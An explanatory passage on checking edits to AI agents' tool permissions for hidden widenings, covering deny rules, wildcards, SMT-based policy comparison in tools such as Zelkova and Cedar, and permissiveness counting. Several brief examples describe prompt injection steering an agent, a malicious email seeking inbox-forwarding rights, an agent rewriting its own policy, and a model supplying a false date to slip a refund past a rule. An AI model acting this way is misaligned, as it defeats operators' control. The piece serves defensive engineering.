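# Checking changes to AI agent permissions for unnoticed increases in authority

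## What an agent's permission catalog is and how an edit can widen it

An AI agent is software that carries out a task step by step, with a large language model picking each step. The model only produces text, so to look up an order or send an email, the agent needs tools, which are operations that other software provides. A tool call names one tool and gives it arguments, for example `refund.issue` with an order number and an amount. Whoever runs the agent limits it mainly by choosing which tools to offer and writing rules about which calls are allowed. The tools and rules make up the agent's permission catalog.

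Operators routinely revise these catalogs because tasks change and vendors release new versions of their tools. Some revisions let the agent do something nobody decided to allow, and a few of these look like cleanup. Reading the edited text is often not enough to find the unintended permissions, partly because of how a call gets from the model to a tool.

### How a call reaches a tool

The program that hosts the model first gives it a list of tool definitions, each with the tool's name, a description of what it does and the format of its arguments. The model reads the user's request, picks a tool and writes a call, which is still only text. The host passes the call to an enforcement point, a program that checks each call against the rules before the tool runs. If the rules permit the call, the tool runs and its result goes back to the model, which may use it to choose the next call. If they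 don't, the agent typically gets an error message and can try something else.

The enforcement point can base its decision on more than the tool's name. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a design in which the input to each decision includes the organisation, the caller and the caller's role, the tool, its arguments, the target (such as a web host or a file path) and a few counters of recent calls.

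The main reason to keep the permission check out of the model's instructions is prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that steer the model. Amazon Web Services' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that operators should treat the model as untrusted and keep the check outside both the agent and the tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows the same principle. Its documentation explains that instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but don't change what the program allows. The tool list and the rules therefore set the outer limit of the agent's authority, and editing a single rule can move that limit even if the model stays the same. Replacing the model doesn't move it.

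The list and the rules overlap a little. The gateway in AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, leaves out of the list any tool that the rules would always deny, so the model never sees it. The rules can still deny a particular call to a tool on the list. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes availability, which is what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which is what it is allowed to invoke.

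Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server answers a `tools/list` request with its tool definitions and a `tools/call` request by running a tool. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, so a good part of an operator's catalog may well come from other people.

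The current version of the standard also puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, and Model Context Protocol (2026) promotes this as a way for gateways to authorize calls without reading their contents. A gateway that checks only the name can distinguish `refund.issue` from `files.export`, but not a refund of 20 from a refund of 2,000, unless the tool's developer has chosen to copy the amount into a header as well.

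### Permit sets and widening

An allow rule describes calls that may go through, and a deny rule describes calls that may not. Under the deny-overrides convention, the enforcement point refuses any call that matches a deny rule, even if the call also matches an allow rule. Cedar, the AWS policy language behind AgentCore, uses this convention. So does Claude Code, where a deny rule on `aws *` blocks every matching command, including ones that a narrower allow rule names. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that also gives deny rules priority, by moving them to the front before it checks a call. Cedar and Progent also refuse any call that no rule matches.

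Now take one version of a policy, $P$. Its permit set $A(P)$ is all the calls it lets through, and its denied set is all the calls it refuses. With deny-overrides and refusal by default,

$$A(P) = \text{Allow}(P) \setminus \text{Deny}(P),$$

where $\text{Allow}(P)$ holds every call that some allow rule matches and $\text{Deny}(P)$ every call that some deny rule matches. The denied set is bigger than $\text{Deny}(P)$, since it also takes in all the calls that no rule mentions.

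An edit from $P$ to $P'$ is a widening if the new permit set is not contained in the old one:

$$A(P') \not\subseteq A(P).$$

In other words, there is at least one call that $P'$ permits and $P$ refused. Shi and colleagues use this test, which a logic solver can settle for their policies. It is stricter than it may look. An edit that withdraws a hundred permissions and adds one is still a widening, even though the policy as a whole got tighter. (Their informal description of an expansion, a "strictly larger" set, would miss that case; the formal definition catches it.)

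Under this formula, an edit can permit a new call by expanding $\text{Allow}$ or by shrinking $\text{Deny}$. A reviewer who checks only the allow rules can miss the second kind of change.

Real systems often have a third kind of rule, which pauses a call until a person approves it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then these ask rules, then allow rules. It is simplest to leave calls that need approval out of the permit set, because the policy alone doesn't allow them. Deleting an ask rule that overrides part of a broad allow rule then correctly counts as a widening. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a structured inventory of an agent's components, includes the removal of approval gates among its test edits, along with added tools, broader permissions and disabled logging. Disabling logging admits no new calls, so it isn't a widening in this sense, although it makes a later widening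 harder to notice.

A widening is quiet when nobody told the people who approved the change that it would give the agent more authority. This depends on how the change was presented, so the same new line can be an open grant in a one-line request titled "raise the refund limit" but a quiet one on page nine of a reformatting job.

### A support agent and three edits

Consider a customer-support agent with four tools: `tickets.read`, `tickets.reply`, `refund.issue` and `files.export`. Its policy has four rules, in which `*` stands for any text:

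```
allow  tickets.*
allow  refund.issue   when amount <= 50
allow  files.export
deny   files.export   when folder matches payroll*
```

This is ordinary. A sample policy from AWS has much the same structure and lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds below $500.

Suppose first that an edit raises the refund limit from 50 to 500. A refund of 200, which the old limit blocked, is now allowed. This openly widens the agent's authority, because the new limit appears in the edit and anyone who approves it can see what they are granting.

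Next, someone shortens `payroll*` to `payroll`. The old rule also covered `payroll-2026` and `payroll_archive`, but the new one covers only the exact name `payroll`. Those other folders drop out of $\text{Deny}(P)$, so the existing unconditional allow rule on `files.export` now lets the agent export them. The edit looks like tidying because it changes no allow rule and removes only a star, which may seem to do nothing if the folder is called `payroll`.

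The same deletion in an allow rule would have narrowed the policy, which is partly why these edits are hard to judge by eye. Small edits also matter in deployed systems such as Claude Code, where removing the space from the pattern `ls *` makes it match the command `lsof`. The AWS engineers give an example in which adding a condition widens the policy. A rule permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products, and an editor adds a second condition to the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The exception now covers fewer orders, so an order for 73 limited-edition units gets a discount that the old rule would have denied, even though adding a condition looks like a restriction.

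The last edit widens the agent's permissions without changing the policy. The vendor of the ticket system releases a version with a new tool, `tickets.delete`, and the existing rule `tickets.*` immediately covers it. The specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explicitly allows a server's set of tools to change over time. Claude Code accepts allow rules that cover every tool of one named server, but skips allow rules with a wildcard broad enough to cover all servers. This limits the exposure to servers that somebody chose, but those servers can still add tools. The same problem exists in Kubernetes, an older system that runs programs across clusters of machines. Its *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that wildcard access extends to types of object that don't exist yet.

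The vendor's edit requires a small change to the definitions. The rule already matched `tickets.delete` last month, so a call to it would have passed the enforcement point, but the server would have rejected it as an unknown tool. If the permit set included such calls, the vendor's edit would not have changed it. It makes more sense to include only calls that the current tools can carry out, so the permit set becomes $A(P, T)$, where $T$ is the set of available tools. The vendor's release changes $T$ to $T'$, and $A(P, T')$ is not contained in $A(P, T)$, even though a comparison of the two policy files shows no difference.

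### Where widening can enter

The three edits take effect through an allow rule, a deny rule and the meaning of a name. There are three more places to check, which the support agent can also illustrate.

| Place | Example edit | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| An allow rule | The refund limit rises from 50 to 500 | A refund of 200 |
| A deny rule | `payroll*` becomes `payroll` | Export of `payroll-2026` |
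| The meaning of a name | The vendor adds `tickets.delete` | Deletion of a ticket |
| Another policy or credential | The export tool's account gains access to the personnel drive | Export of personnel files |
| A usage limit | A daily cap on refunds rises from 3 to 30 | A fourth refund on the same day |
| The right to edit | The agent's account may now write to the policy file | Potentially any call, one edit later |

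What a tool's name covers can change even when no tool is added. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a release in which an existing command-running tool began to accept a choice of shell, so rules written for one shell no longer determined what could run.

Credentials are easy to overlook because they are usually stored in a different file with a different owner. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) describes a plausible hypothetical case. A team is moving from credentials that open a whole workspace to ones that cover a single task. A coding agent, working from an out-of-date copy of the code, adds a connector that reuses the old workspace credential. The connector works, and the tests pass because the test setup authorizes every tool, but the deployed agent can now do more than its task requires. Catching this means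 checking the agent's effective authority, which is what it can do under all its policies, credentials and usage limits together.

Raising a usage limit can also widen an agent's authority without permitting any new individual call. In the main example in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent may send a report to one recipient once. Raising that quota allows a second send with the same recipient, content and tool, so the permit set of individual calls stays the same. Detecting the change requires comparing sequences of calls or including the counters in the description of each call. *Agenra* cites a real case in which an open-source app builder doubled its agent's free-message quota in a single code change. Policy systems increasingly express such limits directly. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that block an action after a set number of runs or keep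 a running total under a budget.

The support agent's original policy has no usage limit, so its rules already allow the agent to pay out 500 in ten refunds of 50. Raising the limit on each refund to 500 therefore adds less authority than it appears to, and an operator worried about total losses should probably worry about the missing usage limit first.

The right to edit the rules, called administration, differs from the right to decide a single call under them. Kubernetes normally stops people from creating roles with more rights than they hold, but a permission called `escalate` lifts that protection, and one called `bind` lets its holder assign people to roles whose rights the holder lacks. Granting either permission doesn't immediately change anyone's access to data, but it lets the holder change that access later. *aiAuthZ* (2026) addresses the equivalent risk for agents by keeping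 the policy store on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials, so that a hijacked agent can't rewrite its own rules.

The same prompt can let a user approve a single call or edit the policy. When Claude Code asks whether it may run `npm test`, the user can approve only that call, or approve it and not be asked again about `npm test *`. The second option writes an allow rule into a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that code repository. A person who picks it to save time has edited the policy, but may not think of it that way.

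### Grants that were always too broad, and grants that somebody wants

Widening is a relation between two versions, so checking for it can't show whether the first version already allowed too much. Suppose the support agent could export a folder called `medical` from its first day, because whoever wrote the deny rule thought only of payroll. That may be a worse mistake than any of the edits above, but a comparison of versions won't find it because no edit introduced it. The comparison also takes the old version as its standard, so once somebody has approved an overbroad policy, every later version that stays within it passes.

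Other checks are needed to catch these faults, and some can be found by examining a single version of a policy. For example, the AWS engineers' analysis flags a rule that permits discounts on orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100 units, which is every order. The `medical` folder is harder to catch because nothing in the policy's logic marks it as a mistake. Kubernetes, whose defaults grant access that not every cluster needs, recommends reviewing existing rights periodically.

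Widening an agent's permissions can be the right decision. The support manager may have raised the refund limit because customers with a broken 80-dollar item were waiting three days for a human. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that a user asks to carry out the tasks listed in an email. At first it needs only to find that email. But the tasks include posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the agent can't finish without permission to read more mail and to post, which an approver should grant. In Zhou and Zhang's terminology, an approval can expand an existing grant as well as permit one sensitive operation. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that the commercial agents they examined also let users modify their policies over time, an option largely missing from the 21 research proposals in their survey.

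A checker that blocked every widening would also encourage people to start with a policy so broad that it never needed widening. It is better for the checker to ask for a decision, which need not take much of people's time. When Shi and colleagues ran their system on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under prompt injection, only 6% of policy updates required approval, though an organisation's edits over a year may need approval more often than a benchmark of short tasks suggests. In the email example, a malicious message tries to add permission to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and that request arrives through the same channel as the legitimate one. Both requests widen the policy, and only somebody who knows what the agent is for can tell which to accept.

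## Proving that a new version of one policy permits nothing new

Testing an edited policy with sample calls can miss new permissions because nobody can try every call. A test suite for the support agent would probably include an attempt to export `payroll`. If somebody shortens the blocked pattern `payroll*` to `payroll`, the enforcement point still refuses that call, so the test passes even though the agent can now export the other payroll folders. Semantic comparison avoids this problem by comparing the calls that two versions permit rather than their text. It turns each version into a logical formula, then looks for any possible call that satisfies the new formula but not the old one.

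### From rules to a formula

A call by the support agent has a tool name $t$ and, depending on the tool, an amount $m$ or a folder $f$. Each rule is a condition on these variables. In the original policy $P$, a call matches an allow rule if

$$(t \text{ starts with "tickets."}) \;\lor\; (t = \text{refund.issue} \land m \le 50) \;\lor\; (t = \text{files.export})$$

and matches the deny rule if

$$t = \text{files.export} \;\land\; (f \text{ starts with "payroll"}),$$

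where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". The policy permits a call if some allow rule matches and no deny rule does. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, write any policy in the AWS cloud's own language this way:

$$F_P = \Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Allow}} [\![S]\!]\Big) \land \lnot \Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Deny}} [\![S]\!]\Big)$$

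Here $[\![S]\!]$ is the condition for rule $S$, the large $\bigvee$ joins the conditions with "or", and $\lnot$ means "not". The calls that satisfy $F_P$ are exactly the permit set.

An edit from $P$ to $P'$ is a widening if some call satisfies

$$F_{P'} \land \lnot F_P.$$

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can check a formula that is true only for calls that the new version permits and the old one refused. The solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist, using built-in rules, called theories, for things like text and whole numbers. Any values it finds describe a witness, which is a concrete call that the new version newly permits. If it proves that none exist, the new version permits nothing new, even among calls nobody would think to test.

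In the payroll edit only the deny rule changes, to $t = \text{files.export} \land f = \text{"payroll"}$. The two versions treat ticket calls and refunds identically, so any witness has to be an export. The new version permits an export if the folder isn't exactly `payroll`, and the old version refused it if the folder starts with `payroll`. The solver therefore needs a folder with

$$(f \text{ starts with "payroll"}) \;\land\; f \ne \text{"payroll"},$$

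and `payroll-2026` will do. The witness is a call to `files.export` with that folder. (Left to itself, a solver might just as well return `payroll0`, since any name with the right beginning works. An operator who wants recognisable witnesses can add the list of real folders to the formula.)

The reverse check, $F_P \land \lnot F_{P'}$, is satisfied only by a folder whose name is exactly `payroll` but doesn't start with `payroll`. No such folder can exist, so the edit removes no permissions. Together, the two checks have four possible outcomes.

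| Does the new version permit a call that the old one refused? | Does the new version refuse a call that the old one permitted? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

A check for widening has to stop incomparable edits as well as more permissive ones, since both permit something new.

A text diff of the payroll edit shows one character deleted from a deny rule, but the reader has to work out what the deletion changes. Searching for wildcards is worse, because the edit removes a star and so looks like an improvement. Backes and colleagues report that some AWS customers had written such pattern searches for their own policies. Their paper illustrates the problem with two message-queue policies that contain the same stars. One accepts a message only if its source is `mytopic`. The other puts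 the prefix `ForAllValues:` before the comparison, which in AWS's language also makes the condition true when the request has no source, so anybody can send messages to the queue.

### Comparing versions without a list of requirements

The method dates back to at least 2005, when *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues) described Margrave, a tool for policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. In the paper's example, a company finds sensitive information on its public web page, and an administrator hurriedly changes the policy. The information disappears from the page, but nobody knows what else the change affected. Ordinary verification would check the new policy against a list of formal requirements, but few organisations have a complete list, while a comparison needs only the old and new versions of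 the policy.

Margrave represents a policy as a decision diagram, which is roughly a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Each question tests for one value that the policy mentions, such as the user role "Faculty" or the action "Assign", and each path ends in permit, deny or not applicable. To compare two versions, Margrave follows both diagrams at once and labels the end of each path with a pair of results, such as "not applicable before, permit now".

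Fisler and colleagues' main example is a university's grading policy. An editor adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. The comparison lists eight combinations of role, action and resource that the policy now permits, and four of them involve external grades, for which faculty are supposed to take final responsibility. A user can see from the list that adding assistants shouldn't have affected external grades, even if no one has written a rule about them. This depends on someone reading the list, and they credit the discovery to a "vigilant user".

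Margrave also lets its user check a property of the change itself, for example that an edit didn't affect external grades. This seems especially useful for widenings that somebody wants. Suppose the support manager has agreed to raise the refund limit to 500. The approver can then ask for a call that satisfies

$$F_{P'} \land \lnot F_P \land \lnot (t = \text{refund.issue} \land m \le 500).$$

If there is no witness, the edit grants only what the manager agreed to. If the edit also includes the payroll change, that change produces a witness. A plain check for new access would fail in both cases, and an approver who expected it to fail because of the refunds might not look further.

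Margrave was already fast enough in 2005. On the policy of Continue, a working system for managing academic conferences, it took about two seconds to build the diagram and two milliseconds to compare two versions. Its main limit was the range of policies it could represent. It covered only part of XACML, without complex conditions or data types such as numbers, and it used one variable for each value that the policy named. Neither version of the payroll rule names `payroll-2026`, so a diagram built this way has no variable for it.

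### Zelkova and the cost of wildcards

Zelkova, the AWS tool that Backes and colleagues describe, handles open-ended patterns by passing them to SMT solvers. It turns a pattern with one or two stars into simple conditions on the text. For example, `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "starts with `cs2` and contains `/Exam`".

This translation has to be exact, because a small error could produce a false proof. For example, the string `abc` starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it doesn't match the pattern `ab*bc`, which requires two `b`s. Zelkova therefore translates the pattern as "starts with `ab`, ends with `bc` and isn't `abc`". With more than two stars, the order of the pieces also matters. Translating `a*b*c*d` as "starts with `a`, contains `b`, contains `c` and ends with `d`" would wrongly accept `acbd`. For such patterns, and for any that use `?` to mean exactly one character, Zelkova uses regular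 expressions, a more powerful notation for text patterns.

A condition in a policy usually becomes two requirements, that the request includes the relevant information and that its value passes the test. With the `ForAllValues:` prefix, the value has to pass only if the information is present. Zelkova represents network addresses as strings of bits, so a solver can prove that the range `11.22.33.0/24`, which fixes the first 24 bits of an address, lies inside `11.22.0.0/16`, which fixes only the first 16. Changing `/24` to `/16` allows 256 times as many addresses, even though the number after the slash is smaller.

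Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the input. Known methods can take exponentially long in the worst cases, but real policies rarely take that long. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formulas. The questions included both comparisons of two policies and built-in checks, such as whether a storage folder is public.

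Hard cases still matter in practice because Zelkova handles millions of questions a day. It runs three solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. Two are general-purpose. AWS wrote the third, an extension for regular expressions, because the general-purpose solvers sometimes never finish on them. For example, both failed to determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. In a sample of a million questions that had a solution, the extension was the fastest only 525 times, often on questions where the other two would have run forever. Zelkova returns "unknown" if all three solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't translate.

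The 2018 version of Zelkova returned one of the four outcomes but no witness, even though the solver had found a witness whenever it reported a difference. Backes and colleagues left showing witnesses to users for future work.

Their paper also introduced a second use of the comparison that became important later. The baseline can be a policy written as an upper limit, rather than an older version. For example, a university might want to let people download files from its storage only when they are on its own network. An administrator writes a policy that permits downloads only from that network but permits every other action from anywhere. Any real policy that is no more permissive than this one satisfies the requirement. The administrator can state the limit in the policy language they already use, without learning a separate notation for requirements.

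### CheckNoNewAccess in a build pipeline

AWS began offering customers this comparison of two policy versions in November 2023, through an operation called `CheckNoNewAccess` that runs on Zelkova. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams approve conforming policies automatically and spend their time on the rest.

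AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* takes the existing policy, the new policy and the policy type. The type is either an identity policy, which grants rights to a user or role, or a resource policy, which controls access to one thing such as a storage folder. The check returns `PASS` if the new version allows no new access and `FAIL` if, in AWS's words, it "might allow new access".

The word "might" covers the cases that Zelkova can't decide. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the service fails a policy when it can't fully determine whether a statement grants new access. This is the right default for a security check because undecided cases then go to a person, but it means that a `FAIL` doesn't prove that the new version grants more access. For a `PASS`, AWS promises a "high degree of assurance" and says that it strives to minimise missed cases, which is a little weaker than a mathematical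 guarantee.

When the service returns `FAIL`, it also gives the position of a responsible statement in the policy, and its label if it has one. If several statements are responsible, it reports only one, so the author has to fix that one and run the check again. A statement number is less helpful than a witness. In the payroll example, the edited deny rule and the unchanged allow rule together create the new access, so identifying either rule doesn't tell the reader that `payroll-2026` is now open.

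AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* demonstrates the check on two small policies. The old one lets users start and stop virtual machines that have the user's own name in an "Owner" tag. The new one permits the same actions without the tag condition, so the check returns `FAIL`. The post also describes a pipeline that runs the check whenever a developer proposes a change to the main copy of the policy files. If the check fails, the pipeline posts the result as a comment on the proposal to help reviewers decide whether to accept it. Teams that want a failed check to stop the build can use AWS's command-line validator. According to PyPI's *cfn-policy-validator*, the validator runs the same comparison on deployment templates and exits with an error code when it has blocking findings. Huawei Cloud's *Checking New Access Granted by Policies* describes a similar check, which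 can't handle a policy made up only of deny statements.

The pipeline in AWS's example doesn't compare a policy with its previous version. It compares it with a fixed reference policy that permits everything except handing certain sensitive roles to other services. This choice makes a big difference to what gets through. A comparison with the previous version detects every widening, however small, but once someone approves a widening it becomes the new baseline, so a long series of reasonable approvals can add up to far more access than anyone would have granted at once. A fixed reference limits the total, but any edit that stays below the limit passes without comment. The payroll edit would pass AWS's example reference, because that reference doesn't restrict file exports. An operator who can afford two checks should probably run both. (AWS charges for each one.)

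### Cedar, a language built for analysis

Zelkova had to cope with a policy language that AWS customers were already using, including its awkward parts. Cedar's designers took the opposite approach and chose the language's features so that analysis would always work. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, wanted the translation into solver formulas to have three properties:

- **Soundness:** if the analysis finds no new access, there is none.
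- **Completeness:** if the analysis reports new access, some real request demonstrates it, so there are no false alarms.
- **Decidability:** a method exists that always reaches an answer, with no need for "unknown" in principle.

They write that no earlier authorization language had a translation with all three. Cedar achieves this by omitting general loops and side effects, keeping text matching basic, and limiting searches to membership in sets and groups. Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, allows much more general rules. But it belongs to a family of languages based on Datalog, and Cutler and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always decide whether two programs in that family are equivalent. An operator who picks the more expressive language may therefore lose the ability to prove that an edit permits nothing new.

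Groups needed careful handling in the translation. Cedar policies can refer to teams, and a team can belong to another team, but never in a circle. A solver that lacks this last fact may report a "witness" that could never occur, in which team A belongs to B and B belongs to A. Stating that no team anywhere belongs to itself, directly or indirectly, would exclude such cases, but statements about all teams make the problem undecidable, and solvers then time out. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a given policy can access only a limited number of teams and other objects, which they can list by reading its text. They add the no-circles condition for just those objects, which is enough to exclude the false alarms.

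Cedar's developers checked much of its design in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. The proofs establish that a matching deny rule always overrides any allow rule, that Cedar refuses any request that no allow rule matches, and that skipping irrelevant policies for speed never changes a decision. Another proof covers Cedar's validator, which checks policies for errors such as references to nonexistent attributes. Writing these proofs exposed several bugs. In 2024 the proof that the solver translation is sound and complete existed only on paper, and a Lean version was under way. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* later announced an open-source translator that comes with the finished Lean proofs.

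AWS writes there that analysis results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". That claim rests on both proof and testing. The proofs are about the Lean model, but a separate Rust program decides real requests. Cutler and colleagues check that the two give the same answers on large numbers of randomly generated policies and requests. These checks had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by the time of their paper. This is a strong form of testing, and for most operators a remaining mismatch is probably a much smaller risk than a badly written rule.

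The analysis is fast, at least on small examples. Cutler and colleagues tried it on three sample applications, modelled on a document store, a code-hosting site and a to-do list. Checking whether a rewritten policy was equivalent to the original typically took about 45 to 134 milliseconds, depending on the application and on whether the rewrite was correct.

AWS's Cedar Analysis toolkit includes a command-line tool that compares two sets of policies and reports one of four outcomes for each combination of user type, action and resource type. In AWS's worked example, a photo-sharing service has one rule that lets people view their own photos and anyone's image files that aren't private. A developer splits it into three rules, one for owners, one for image files and one that blocks private files. The comparison returns "Less Permissive" because the blocking rule also stops owners from seeing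 their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the rule for image files makes the two versions equivalent. The tool can also check a single set of policies for rules that have no effect, conditions that nothing can satisfy and actions that are blocked entirely. AWS calls the tool a reference implementation for learning and trying out ideas, so a team that wants to rely on it should expect to do some development of its own.

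### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the gateway checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. Cedar's analysis needs a schema, which lists the possible actions and the type of each argument. AWS generates the schema from the tools' MCP definitions, so `refund.issue` would become an action whose amount is a number. The operator can write the rules by hand, or describe them in plain language and have a language model draft them. The analysis then looks for mistakes in the model's draft.

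A comparison covers every call that fits the schema, so a reviewer doesn't need to predict which calls the agent's model will write, even if an attacker manipulates it. In the previous section's discount example, an extra condition on an exception lets through an order for 73 limited-edition units. The comparison returns "Equivalent" for refunds and "More permissive" for discounts, so the reviewer knows to look at the discount tool without having to reason about exceptions.

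AgentCore runs some analysis automatically when an operator attaches policies to a gateway, and rejects the policies if it finds an error. AWS says this step checks the whole set of policies for logical errors, such as rules that conflict or make each other redundant. In one of its examples, one rule allows gold customers refunds below 100 and another denies them all refunds below 500, so no gold customer can get a refund. The shortened payroll rule contains no such error and would presumably pass. AWS offers the comparison between versions through the open-source command-line tool, so an operator who wants to catch widenings should run that tool as part of their own review process. Repairs need the same comparison, because the obvious way to fix the gold-customer conflict is to delete the deny rule, which also widens the policy.

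### Measuring how much an edit adds

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a change that adds one folder from a change that grants access to everything. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts the solutions of $F_{P'} \land \lnot F_P$ instead of looking for just one. Because text can be arbitrarily long, the method sets a maximum length. The program represents the formula as an automaton, a network of states in which each allowed string is a path, and counts the paths. *Quacky* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) turns this method into an open-source tool for the policy languages of AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The tool is slower than a yes-or-no check, and its average times for real policies ranged from about one second to 31 seconds, depending on the cloud service.

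Their leading example is AWS's December 2021 change to the policy for its own automated support systems. The edit was meant to add some actions, but one of those it added was `s3:GetObject`, which reads the contents of stored files. After a bot published the change, people who knew AWS well objected, and AWS removed that action. Eiers and colleagues counted the permitted requests in simplified versions of the three policies, with resource names of up to 100 characters.

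| Version | Actions permitted | Requests permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | $4.09 \times 10^{138}$ |
| With `s3:GetObject` | 47 | $2.22 \times 10^{205}$ |
| After AWS removed it | 46 | $1.78 \times 10^{205}$ |

Eiers and colleagues also removed a different action, `s3:DescribeJob`, and the count stayed at $2.22 \times 10^{205}$ to the precision they give. The count therefore shows whether an action applies to a huge number of resources, which a list of 47 actions doesn't show.

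However, the count measures danger poorly even in this example. Adding `s3:GetObject` raised the total by about 25%, far less than the "almost an order of magnitude" the paper mentions. The corrected policy still permits around $10^{66}$ times as many requests as the original. By this measure, AWS undid only about a fifth of the widening, even though it removed the part people had objected to. The count mostly reflects how many different names someone could type and has little to do with what is stored under them.

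For the support agent, the ranking of the two edits depends on which folders are counted. With folder names of up to 20 characters, drawn from the 66 characters that Eiers and colleagues allow, the payroll edit adds about $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible exports. Raising the refund limit from 50 to 500 adds only 450 whole-number amounts for each order, so the payroll edit looks far larger. But if the company has only two other payroll folders, `payroll-2026` and `payroll_archive`, the payroll edit adds two exports and the refund edit looks larger. Eiers and colleagues note that users can supply the list of known resources, and an operator who wants meaningful counts should do so. Even then, somebody has to decide how many refunds are as bad as one leaked payroll folder.

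Counting works better when the things counted are roughly interchangeable, as network addresses are. D’Antoni (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control*, describes a rule in Zelkova's public-access check that treats a policy as public if it admits more than $2^{24}$ addresses, or about 17 million. AWS chose that threshold after talking to customers. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), which studies policies written by language models, compares pairs of policies by counting what each allows that the other does not.

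A third option is to describe the access in words or patterns instead of giving one witness or a count. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* presents the method behind AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which summarizes a policy as a short list of findings that together cover every request it can grant. Each finding takes less than a second to compute. For the payroll edit, a reviewer would learn more from a finding such as "export of any folder that starts with `payroll`, except `payroll` itself" than from either the witness `payroll-2026` or the count $4.6 \times 10^{23}$.

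### What the proof takes for granted

If the solver reports that no call satisfies $F_{P'} \land \lnot F_P$, that is a proof about two formulas. It applies to the agent only under some assumptions.

The first is that the list of tools stays fixed. Cedar's comparison command takes two policy files but only one schema, so it compares both versions against the same tools and can't detect the vendor's addition of `tickets.delete`. In a subtler example from Cutler and colleagues, which models a code-hosting site, a developer replaces two rules, one for the action "write" and one for "triage", with a single rule for any action in a list of those two. The versions are equivalent only while no other action belongs to either of these as a subgroup. If someone later adds one under "write", the single rule covers it but the old pair doesn't, so the proof no longer applies even though neither policy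 file has changed. An operator should therefore regenerate the schema and repeat the analysis whenever a tool definition changes, and also compare the list of permitted tools before and after.

The old policy also has to be right, because the proof shows only that the new version permits nothing the old one didn't. A fixed reference policy can catch a permission that was too broad from the start, such as permission to export the `medical` folder, if whoever writes the reference policy thinks of medical records.

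AWS states that AgentCore's policies apply to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If a developer connects the agent directly to the file store, to save time or to debug something, the deny rule doesn't apply to exports over that connection, and neither do proofs about the rule. `CheckNoNewAccess` considers only the policies it receives and can't look up outside facts, such as whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. Other policies and credentials can also change what the agent can do, even if this policy stays the same.

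Finally, the enforcement point has to receive true information. In one of AWS's examples, an allow rule for discounts depends on the customer's tier, which comes from a login token that the model can't alter. Another example denies refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the tool call's arguments, which the model writes. Even if a solver proves that an edit leaves the 90-day rule as strict as before, a model that supplies the wrong date can still get a late refund past the rule, unless the refund tool looks up the order.

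## Widening that appears only when policies, credentials and usage limits are combined

A proof that an edited policy permits nothing new rules out added authority only if that policy alone decides the agent's calls. In a cloud such as AWS, several policies with different owners often apply to the same request. An agent may also have permission to change those policies, a credential broader than the policy behind it, or a spending limit shared with other agents. In any of these cases, an edit can add authority that comparing single calls under one policy would miss.

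### Two policies for one request

*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a logical model of the program that decides whether to allow about a billion AWS requests per second. Its main example involves a role, which is an identity that people or programs can take on temporarily. The role, Ace, belongs to account 111 and is used to request a file from Photo, a storage folder in account 222. Both Ace's identity policy and Photo's resource policy affect whether the request is allowed.

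| Case | Ace's identity policy | Photo's resource policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Allows account 111 | Refuse |
| B | Allows reading from Photo | None | Refuse |
| C | Allows reading from Photo | Allows account 111 | Allow |

In case C, Photo's owner trusts account 111 as a whole, and that account's administrator has passed the access on to Ace. The owner doesn't need to know that Ace exists.

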